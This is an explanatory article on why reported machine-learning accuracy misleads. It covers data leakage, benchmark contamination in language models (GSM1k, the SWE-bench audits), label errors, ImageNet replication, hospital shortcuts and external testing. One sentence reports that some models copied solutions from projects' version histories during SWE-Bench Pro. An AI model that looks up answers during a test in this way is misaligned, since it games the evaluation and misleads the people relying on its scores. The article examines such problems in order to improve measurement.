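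We can't estimate an overall rate of leakage from the 648 papers, because they aren't a random sample. A single review of law papers contributed 156 of them, out of the 171 it examined. Among the reviews that state how many papers they examined, the share with errors ranges from 15% to 100%. The list also defines leakage broadly, including papers with no separate test data and papers whose test data left out difficult cases, such as borderline cases of autism.

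The true number is probably much higher. Most reviewers read the papers but not the code, and many fields have had no review. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the count "a vast underestimate".

They also re-analysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested predictions on held-out data and shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and all four had leakage.

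The most striking case is a paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier draft by Kapoor and Narayanan, reports that over 95% of the values in that paper's test set were missing. Of the 90 variables in the model, 70 had no values in the test set. Muchlinski and colleagues had filled these gaps using the training and test data together, including whether each test case had ended in war. The filled-in values therefore reproduced the relationship between the variables and war that the model had learned in training. When Kapoor and Narayanan filled in the two sets separately, the complex model did no better than logistic regression.

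Two other teams reused the filled-in training data and so repeated the error. One of them, which had set out to criticise the original paper, had reported a lead of 0.14 in AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen war a higher risk than a randomly chosen case of peace. After correction, the lead was 0.01. The fourth paper used other datasets' records of civil wars as variables, which are nearly the same as the outcome it was predicting. Kapoor and Narayanan found these errors by reading the code and couldn't have found any of them from the papers' text. A published description of a clean split is therefore weak evidence unless the code is available.

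### Contamination in language models

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which often includes published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Developers can search the training text for long runs of words that also occur in a test and delete them, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't run the search because most developers keep their training text private.

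Outsiders can sometimes measure how probable the text of a test is according to the model. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For each problem they computed

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where *c* is the number of characters in the problem and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to each piece of text after seeing what comes before it. A high value suggests that the model has met the text in training.

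Zhang and colleagues compared these values with the results of a more direct test. Human writers produced GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8k, without help from any language model. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. A second person then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the researchers kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8k.

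The new test, GSM1k, seems to have been a fair match for GSM8k. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and chance could explain the difference. In 15 minutes, other people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8k, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both tests. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, did 6% worse but still solved more than half of the new problems.

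Contamination explains only part of these drops. Models that gave GSM8k a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b gave the lowest and highest probabilities but had similar drops. Developers may also have trained on problems written to resemble GSM8k, or chosen between model versions by their GSM8k scores. A twin test detects the effects of contamination and both of these practices but can't separate them.

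A twin test also misses contamination that doesn't change the score. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developers cleaned the data for that model alone. They suspect that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Small effects are also hard to detect, because a score of 80% on 1,205 problems has a margin of error of 2.3 points.

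Testers can also use only items that are newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, records when each one appeared, so testers can leave out the older ones. This rules out exact copies if the developer's stated cutoff date is right. It doesn't rule out new problems that closely resemble old ones, and a falling score might only mean that recent problems are harder. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a comparison by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who found gaps of 32% to 62.5% on two older programming tests between performance on the problems most and least similar to the training data. Problems of a common type may also be easier, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

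Private test sets keep the items off the internet. They protect a test only while its owners limit access, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on these questions, but held back a few extra problems in case any did. Outsiders also can't check a private test for wrong answers or faulty graders.

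### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a test that developers abandoned. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects written in Python. A model gets each report and the project's code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests from the project then check that the fix solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

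Some of those tests rejected good fixes, and some reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI therefore had experienced programmers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and released the 500 it kept on 13 August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company needed a more reliable measure partly because it uses programming ability to judge how much risk a model poses by acting autonomously. Developers soon quoted SWE-bench Verified scores in most major launches, and buyers used them to choose tools.

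On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and advised others to do the same. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were holding it back. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six programmers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

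- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the report didn't mention. One set of tests required a function with the exact name `get_annotation`, so a working fix with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra work. One report described a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

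The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most 83.6%, and the best result was already within three points of that.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on the 500-task benchmark. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

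To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the report and the exact code change when given only a task's ID. This is strong evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI also says that models did better on tasks they had seen, but it does not estimate how many points this added.

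OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from the company Scale AI, as the replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation with this test. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

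The second audit used AI agents as well as programmers. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while programmers working separately found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Some of these tasks had tests that were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The first audit was unlikely to find such tests, because it looked only at tasks that a model often failed. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 passes, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements or memorised solutions could explain those passes.

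Models can also look up the answer during the test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. Testers can prevent this by deleting the later history from the model's copy of the project.

OpenAI named no successor and asked for new tests that experienced programmers write for the purpose. As Ganhotra points out, it also didn't publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. Publishing those verdicts would have been more useful than another recommendation.

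### Wrong labels and faulty graders

Ordinary classifiers have the same problem when labels in the test set are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured how common wrong labels are in ten well-known datasets. They used trained classifiers to flag the examples whose predicted category disagreed most strongly with the label. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label. About half of the examples checked were errors.

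| Dataset | Content | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
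| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average rate of wrong labels is 3.3%. The true rate could be higher, because nobody checked the examples that the classifiers hadn't flagged. But "wrong" here includes ambiguous cases. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, workers agreed on a single different label for only 1,428. In the rest, they saw both the labelled object and the alternative, saw neither, or couldn't agree.

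Wrong labels can move a score in either direction. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 X-rays have the wrong label. If all 30 are among the classifier's 50 apparent mistakes, it was really right on 980 images, or 98%. If all 30 are among its 950 apparent successes, its true accuracy is 92%. When the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the labelling mistakes, and there are only two classes, the true accuracy is

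$$\frac{A - e}{1 - 2e} = \frac{0.95 - 0.03}{1 - 0.06} \approx 97.9\%$$

where *e* is the share of wrong labels. So random labelling mistakes make a good classifier look worse than it is.

Labelling mistakes often follow a pattern, though. If the same radiologists labelled the training images and tended to overlook the same faint cases, the classifier may have learned to overlook them too. Similarly, Northcutt and colleagues found that on mislabelled images in ImageNet and CIFAR-10, larger networks predicted the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels didn't change the overall ranking of models on either dataset. But if the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet had been 6% higher, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

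Automatic graders for language models make similar mistakes. The program that scored GSM1k took the last number in each response as the answer, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the model wrote another number after it. Zhang and colleagues had people regrade some models' badly formatted answers and found no major change in the results.

The X-ray team could ask radiologists to reread the 50 images that the classifier apparently got wrong. Correcting only those labels can only raise the score, so the radiologists should also reread a random sample of the 950 images it apparently got right, without knowing which group each image came from or what the classifier answered.

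## Measuring accuracy on newly collected data

Even if the X-ray team's test images are correctly labelled and free of leaks, the 95% accuracy describes only a single archive. To learn how well the classifier does on other images, someone has to collect some and score it on them. The least demanding test uses new images collected the same way as the originals. A test at another hospital is more demanding, and closer to what a buyer needs to know.

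### Repeating the original recipe

After researchers had been tuning classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for both by following the original procedures. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes how they built the new CIFAR-10 set. The original pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 picture to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords in each of the ten classes. Matching the keywords mattered because the most common one for airplanes was "stealth_bomber", so a new set full of ordinary airliners would have tested classifiers on different kinds of airplanes from the original.

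One author then chose about 9,000 unused pictures under these keywords, following the original labelling instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. They drew about 2,000 of the remaining pictures in the original keyword proportions, leaving out near-copies of anything in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the pictures until the set was final, so no network's results could influence the selection.

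For ImageNet, the researchers went back to the photo site Flickr and collected photographs from about the same years as the originals. Paid workers saw a class name above a grid of 48 photographs and clicked the ones that belonged to the class. The share of workers who click a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognise. The grids also included some original ImageNet photographs, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. They then picked ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, matching the spread of selection frequencies in the original set.

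Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error can't explain drops of this size, since it is about 1 point for either new set. The new scores followed the old ones closely, though:

$$\text{CIFAR-10:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 72.7$$

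$$\text{ImageNet:}\quad \text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

A lead of 1 point on the old CIFAR-10 images became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new ones. The newest models, which had been tuned the most, lost the least, so Recht and colleagues think reuse of the test sets is unlikely to explain the drops. They concede that reuse might have caused the same drop in every model's accuracy, which wouldn't show up in these slopes.

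"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the drop in accuracy to harder images and supports this with an experiment. It compares three new ImageNet test sets drawn from the same pool of Flickr photographs. All three had correct labels and differed only in how selection frequencies were used to choose the images. The photographs in the original ImageNet test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

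| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any photograph at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A choice that most papers would mention in one sentence, if at all, changed accuracy by 14 points. The accuracies of all the convolutional networks since AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, differ by about as much.

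### The reply by Engstrom and colleagues

The matched set in that table has nearly the same selection frequency as the original, so its photographs should be about equally hard, yet accuracy fell by almost 12 points. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the drop to the matching itself.

Each selection frequency came from only about ten workers, so it was partly luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a large pile of fair coins ten times. The few that land heads every time have the same record as two-headed coins, but about half of their next flips will be tails. The Flickr photographs were like the fair coins because they still included unclear ones, which ImageNet's makers had removed from their own set. If eight out of ten workers selected a Flickr photograph, luck was more likely to have raised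 its score than that of an ImageNet photograph selected by the same number.

They also work out the effect in a simple model. Let the true selection frequencies follow one beta distribution for ImageNet, Beta(*α* + 1, *β*), and a slightly lower one for Flickr, Beta(*α*, *β*). If *n* workers rate each photograph, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

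With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, the weights are 71% and 29%, so 29% of the supposedly matched set is no clearer than unfiltered Flickr photographs. Adding workers shrinks that share, but it never reaches zero with a finite number of them.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers rate each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. After they corrected for this, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. Some of the remaining drop may come from photographs with several correct labels. If a picture shows a desk with a monitor on it and the official label is "desk", the answer "monitor" counts as an error. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds that such pictures contribute to the drop.

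The reply mostly settles the argument over ImageNet. Recht and colleagues were right that harder images caused the drop, but about two thirds of it came from a flaw in the replication, so the drop is poor evidence that ImageNet classifiers are fragile. The correction doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, whose replication didn't match pictures on a noisy score, and it doesn't weaken the evidence that reusing test sets did no damage. Anyone who matches new test cases to old ones risks the same error. For example, if the X-ray team had one radiologist rate each image's difficulty and matched a second hospital's images on those ratings, it should have someone else rate the chosen images again.

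### Shortcuts between hospitals

New images collected in the same way as the old ones usually contain the same shortcuts, so testing on them can hide a network's reliance on those shortcuts. The best-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 images from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images and about 1% of the images from each of the other two. A network trained to recognise which institution an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

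So a network trained on images from both hospitals could classify most of them correctly by recognising the hospital. If it labelled every Mount Sinai image as pneumonia and every NIH image as healthy, it would catch about 91% of the pneumonia cases and clear about 80% of the other images without using anything in the lungs. This rule has an AUC of 0.86, where AUC is the chance that an ill patient scores above a healthy one, counting ties as half. The real network had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out images from the two hospitals, but 0.82 on images from Indiana, where the hospital cue was useless.

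That fall alone doesn't prove that the network used the shortcut, since Indiana differs in other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore resampled the training images so that only the pneumonia rates changed. With equal rates at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the shortcut raised the network's score on held-out images, but the network did significantly worse in Indiana than on those images.

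Networks can also use patients' characteristics as shortcuts. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yang and colleagues in which networks could predict patients' race from chest X-rays. The models that relied on such cues did worse in new settings.

### How much accuracy falls elsewhere

Measured changes at new sites vary widely, from clear gains to losses of more than 40 points. Suleman and colleagues reviewed six studies of CT and MRI scans and found a modest median fall in AUC of about 0.03. The exception was a network for finding broken neck vertebrae, which Harper and colleagues tested at a trauma centre. Its sensitivity (the share of patients with fractures it detects) rose from 85% to 86%, but its specificity (the share of patients without fractures it clears) fell from 94% to 70%. The test included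 only 50 patients without fractures, and the Wilson interval for the 70% runs from 56% to 81%, so the fall is real but its size is uncertain. *SpineMAE*, a paper on a rival fracture detector, lists a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.85 for the same network.

Suleman and colleagues write that performance was lower in all six studies, but the figures they list are more mixed. A network that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on chest scans lost 4.5 percentage points of sensitivity and gained 4 points of specificity. Its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, so it ranked patients almost as well as before. The cut-off for calling a scan positive fell in a different place among the new patients' scores, which a hospital can correct much more easily than a loss of ability to tell the two diseases apart.

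*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) reviewed 264 studies with a median accuracy of 95.3%. Only ten reported comparable results on both the original data and external data. Performance on the external data was lower in eight of those and higher in two. Among the six that reported accuracy, the change ranged from −29.0 to +1.8 percentage points. In another of the ten, balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%, depending on the external data.

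Models that predict kidney injury in intensive care show a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists AUC on both the original and new patients for 12 studies. AUC fell in eight of these, rose in three, and stayed within overlapping ranges in one. The largest fall was 0.13. The largest rise was from 0.78 to 0.95, probably because the new patients were easier to tell apart, since AUC depends on how much patients who develop kidney injury differ from those who don't.

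| Task | Measure | Original data | New data | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken neck vertebrae (CT) | Specificity | 94% | 70% | Suleman and colleagues |
| Cancer spread to bone (CT) | Accuracy | 92.3% | 91.1% | Suleman and colleagues |
| Parkinson's from voice | AUC | 0.98 | 0.78 | Pinto Neto and Pinho |
| Parkinson's from brain waves | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% | Pinto Neto and Pinho |
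| Kidney injury, next two days | AUC | 0.787 | 0.656 | Shi and colleagues |
| Kidney injury, during intensive care | AUC | 0.733 | 0.781 | Shi and colleagues |

These studies don't give a standard amount to subtract from every reported accuracy, because there are few of them and researchers who publish both internal and external results may differ from the many who never test on external data. The broadest count comes from an older review that Suleman and colleagues cite. Of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, 81% did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUC. A reader who knows only the internal score should expect some loss on external data, possibly a large one.

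Training on data from several hospitals seems to help. The bone-cancer network in the table was trained this way, and Suleman and colleagues found smaller losses in accuracy among such models. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just six studies and they differ in many other ways. Zech and colleagues' experiment also shows that pooling hospitals' data can have the opposite effect when the disease is much more common at one of them.

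### What a positive result means

Even if a classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity at the new hospital, a different share of its positive results may be correct there. If both are 95% and half of 1,000 patients are ill, the classifier detects 475 of the 500 ill patients and raises 25 false alarms among the 500 healthy ones, so 95% of its positive results are correct.

Now let 2% be ill. The classifier detects 19 of the 20 ill patients and raises 49 false alarms among the 980 healthy ones. Only 19 of its 68 positive results are right, or 28%. Its accuracy is 95% in both places. In general, if π is the share of patients who are ill, the probability that a positive result is right (the positive predictive value) is

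$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi}{\text{sensitivity} \times \pi + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \pi)}$$

Something similar happened to the prize-winning models from the 2022 contest that produced Harper's fracture network. Hu, Patel and Ball (2024), in *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture*, tested seven of the eight on a year of emergency scans from a Toronto trauma centre. Fractures appeared in 46% of scans in the contest's final test set, but in 4.2% of the hospital's scans without contrast dye, the type the contest used. The models' average positive predictive value fell from 93% to 35%. The lower fracture rate would have reduced it to about 40% even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

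Average accuracy rose from 91.0% to 91.8% even though average sensitivity fell from 87% to 67%. When only one scan in 24 shows a fracture, accuracy depends almost entirely on how often the model clears healthy patients. A program that never reported a fracture would have been 95.8% accurate. The most accurate of the seven models, at 96.1%, found only 17 of the 55 fractures. Where a disease is rare, an accuracy figure is of little use unless sensitivity is reported with it.

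### Whether rankings carry over

Defenders of headline scores can argue that the scores are mainly for comparing models. If accuracy falls similarly for every model on new data, the best model in the paper is still the best one to use. There is good evidence for this in image recognition, where Recht and colleagues found few changes in rank on their new test sets. They also suggest a simple model to explain why.

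Give each image a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². Give each classifier a skill *s*, and let it get an image of difficulty *τ* right with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier for the best of eight scores. Its accuracy over the whole test set is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A new test set changes *μ* and *σ* but not the models' skills. Applying the inverse of Φ to the old and new accuracies puts them on a straight line, and the models keep the same ranking. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation, but it helps account for the slope of 1.7 on CIFAR-10. After the inverse is applied, the slope between the best and worst networks they list is about 1.0. Most of the apparent extra gain for good models therefore comes from scores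 being closer together near 100%.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked the pattern with 204 ImageNet models. On the photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected, a model's ordinary accuracy predicted its new accuracy almost perfectly. It did nearly as well on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, and on one set of video frames. This gives a way to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. Let β(*x*) be the new accuracy that one would expect of a standard model with an old accuracy of *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is

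$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f))$$

Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly better on the new images. On the ImageNet line above, a standard model with 80% should get 68.6% and one with 90% should get 79.7%, so the first model's effective robustness is +6.4 points and the second's is −3.7. Taori and colleagues fit their line on a transformed scale, but the idea is the same. High effective robustness isn't enough to recommend a model, because a training method can raise it while lowering both accuracies. Training against adversarial examples did this on average for one common network on video frames.

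Most models that Taori and colleagues tested were close to the line, including most of those trained specifically for robustness. Accuracy on artificially altered images was at best a weak predictor of accuracy on natural ones. The models above the line were mainly those trained on far more images, such as one trained on a billion Instagram photographs, which had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. But more data did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line.

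The line also bends when the new images were chosen because a particular model got them wrong. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while accuracy rises steeply among stronger models.

Shortcuts are a more serious exception, because they give models two ways to score well. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which 90% of the examples came from a majority group and 10% from a minority. In one dataset, the majority pictures showed cats indoors and dogs outdoors, while the minority showed cats outdoors and dogs indoors. They tested the models on equal numbers of examples from both groups. Plotted against each other, old and new accuracy followed a curve instead of a line, and the curve bent more when the shortcut was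 stronger. In some ranges, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority.

Small differences are enough to reverse a ranking in this way. Suppose model A gets 95% of the majority group and 60% of the minority group right, while model B gets 92% and 80%. On data with the original 90:10 mix, A is more accurate overall, with 91.5% against B's 90.8%. If the groups are equal in size, B is more accurate, with 86% against A's 77.5%.

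Medical tests also show reversals, as well as large gaps between models that had looked equal. *Elbow trauma in children* compares two X-ray models that had AUCs of 0.983 and 0.975 on the original hospital's images, but 0.916 and 0.793 on images of 120 patients from elsewhere. For the seven contest winners that Hu and colleagues tested, the correlation between contest rank and rank by AUC at the hospital was only about 0.1 on scans without dye, but about 0.7 on scans with dye. The contest's fifth-placed model came last on both. The seven models' contest scores were nearly equal, so any ranking of them would be hard to reproduce, and most of their confidence intervals at the hospital overlapped.

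The main weakness in this defence is that it relies on models of widely differing accuracy. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83%, and almost any sensible test would rank models that varied this much in a similar order. Buyers and prize committees usually choose between models within a point or two of each other, where the old ranking is least reliable, even on ordinary photographs. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, and the fourth came first.

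The defence works much better for the field's history. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

The ImageNet results support the idea that a benchmark can overstate accuracy and still show which method is better. AlexNet beat the older methods on ImageNet in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, and the researchers who switched to neural networks as a result made the right decision. On the new photographs, AlexNet's accuracy is 44.0% instead of 56.5%, but its lead over an older method is 19.9 points instead of 21.4. Recht and colleagues' version of the older method scored below its published results,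 so the true lead was probably smaller on both sets.

Hardt's earlier work with Avrim Blum may also explain why constant reuse of the test set did so little harm. Their Ladder algorithm updates a team's leaderboard score only when a new entry clearly beats the team's previous best. This limits how much anyone can learn about the test answers by trying small variations. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers may unintentionally follow a similar rule, since they mostly build on clear improvements and ignore the rest. Recht and colleagues consider this possible, but they think it equally possible that the networks were too similar to overfit in different ways.

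A hospital that wants to know how many cases of pneumonia a classifier will miss needs to measure the classifier's accuracy on its own patients.

### Planning an external test

The choice of sites depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to buy the X-ray classifier should test it on its own recent patients, whatever the results elsewhere. A developer who claims that it works "in hospitals" needs to test it at several that differ in their scanners, patients and rates of pneumonia, and that supplied none of the training data. Shi and colleagues list a kidney model whose AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on one external dataset and to 0.68 on another, so either result alone would have been misleading.

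At each site, the safest rule is to take every eligible patient over a fixed period. Hu and colleagues included all adult emergency scans of the neck for suspected injury in 2022. They therefore found a problem that couldn't be seen in the contest data, which left out scans with contrast dye, even though trauma centres use it routinely. On those scans the models' average specificity was 72%, compared with 94% in the contest, partly because they mistook bright blood vessels for fractures. The test wasn't purely external, since the hospital had also supplied scans for the contest, but no patient was in both datasets.

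The number of cases should follow from the precision one needs, and the number of ill patients is usually what limits it. To measure a sensitivity *p* to within plus or minus *d*, one needs about

$$\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

ill patients. For the pneumonia classifier's 83% and a margin of 5 points, that is 217. If 20% of the hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, it needs about 1,085 images. If 2% do, it needs nearly 11,000. Hu and colleagues had a whole year of scans, but only 55 fractures in the group without dye, so the best model's sensitivity of 80% had an interval from 68% to 88%.

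Detecting a change in a figure takes more cases than measuring the new figure alone, because the original is uncertain too. The team's 83% came from 200 ill patients. With 217 at the new hospital, only a difference of more than about 7 points would be distinguishable from chance variation.

When the disease is rare, a hospital can save effort by taking all the ill patients from a long period and a random sample of the healthy ones. Sensitivity and specificity are still valid, but accuracy and positive predictive value depend on the share of ill patients in the sample, so the hospital has to recompute them with its real rate of illness. It should still select patients by a fixed rule. Suleman and colleagues rated Harper's test, which used 50 fractured and 50 healthy necks, at high risk of bias in patient selection.

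Before anyone runs the classifier on the new images, the testers should write down:

- the exact version of the classifier, how they will prepare the images, and the cut-off above which a score counts as positive;
- which patients count, how many they need, and what happens to unreadable images;
- who decides the correct diagnosis, from what evidence, and without seeing the classifier's answer;
- the main measures, and the lowest sensitivity and specificity they would accept.

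The cut-off matters most, because choosing it on the new data makes the model look more accurate than it will be in use. Hu and colleagues set each model's cut-off on contest data and kept it fixed. On scans with dye, one model found all 75 fractures but cleared only 73 of 446 patients without fractures, a specificity of 16%. Its AUC was still 0.87, so much of the problem was the cut-off. A hospital could choose a new cut-off using some of its own scans and test it on others.

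For every model tested, the report should give the counts of right and wrong answers, with intervals, separately for ill and healthy patients. Pinto Neto and Pinho recommend this because a single accuracy figure can hide poor results in the smaller group. Testers should also expect some errors in the official diagnoses. In Toronto, a neuroradiologist reviewed the cases where the models and the hospital's radiologists disagreed, and found that ten of the models' supposed false alarms were fractures the radiologists had missed.

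## Testing with altered inputs, changed wording and repeated runs

A test at another hospital covers only the conditions that occurred there. If that hospital's scanner worked well all year, the test doesn't show how the model handles blurred or underexposed images. In a stress test, testers change the inputs on purpose to find out where a model fails. For language models they also reword the questions, and for any system whose output varies from run to run they repeat the same task several times.

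### The procedure for a stress test

The X-ray team should first list the changes its classifier will encounter in use. Radiographers could suggest these, such as patients lying at an angle, images that are too dark, and files that the hospital's software compresses heavily. The team should base the strength of each change on records if possible. For example, if it measures the tilt in a few hundred recent X-rays, it can test the classifier at the typical tilt and at the tilt that only one image in a hundred exceeds.

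Without such records, it's safest to test a range of strengths and report them all. In *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, Maheshwari (2022) did this for four standard networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The table gives the accuracy of three of them under some of the changes.

| Change | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
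| None | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| Rotated by 10° | 74.5% | 77.1% | 74.4% |
| Rotated by 45° | 60.9% | 65.9% | 59.9% |
| Enlarged 1.5 times | 71.3% | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| Noise, up to 20% of the brightness range | 52.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| Noise, up to 40% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 42.6% |
| Upside down | 51.6% | 54.1% | 46.9% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but ViT-B/16 leads by 10 points under the weaker noise and trails by nearly 5 on upside-down images. Maheshwari also questions whether published gains of a few points matter, since a trivial change such as a 10° rotation can lower accuracy by more than 1 point, which might exceed the gain. But the rotation lowers all the networks' scores by similar amounts, so the more accurate network keeps its lead. ResNet-152 is 2.2 points ahead of ResNet-50 on ordinary images and 2.6 points ahead after the rotation.

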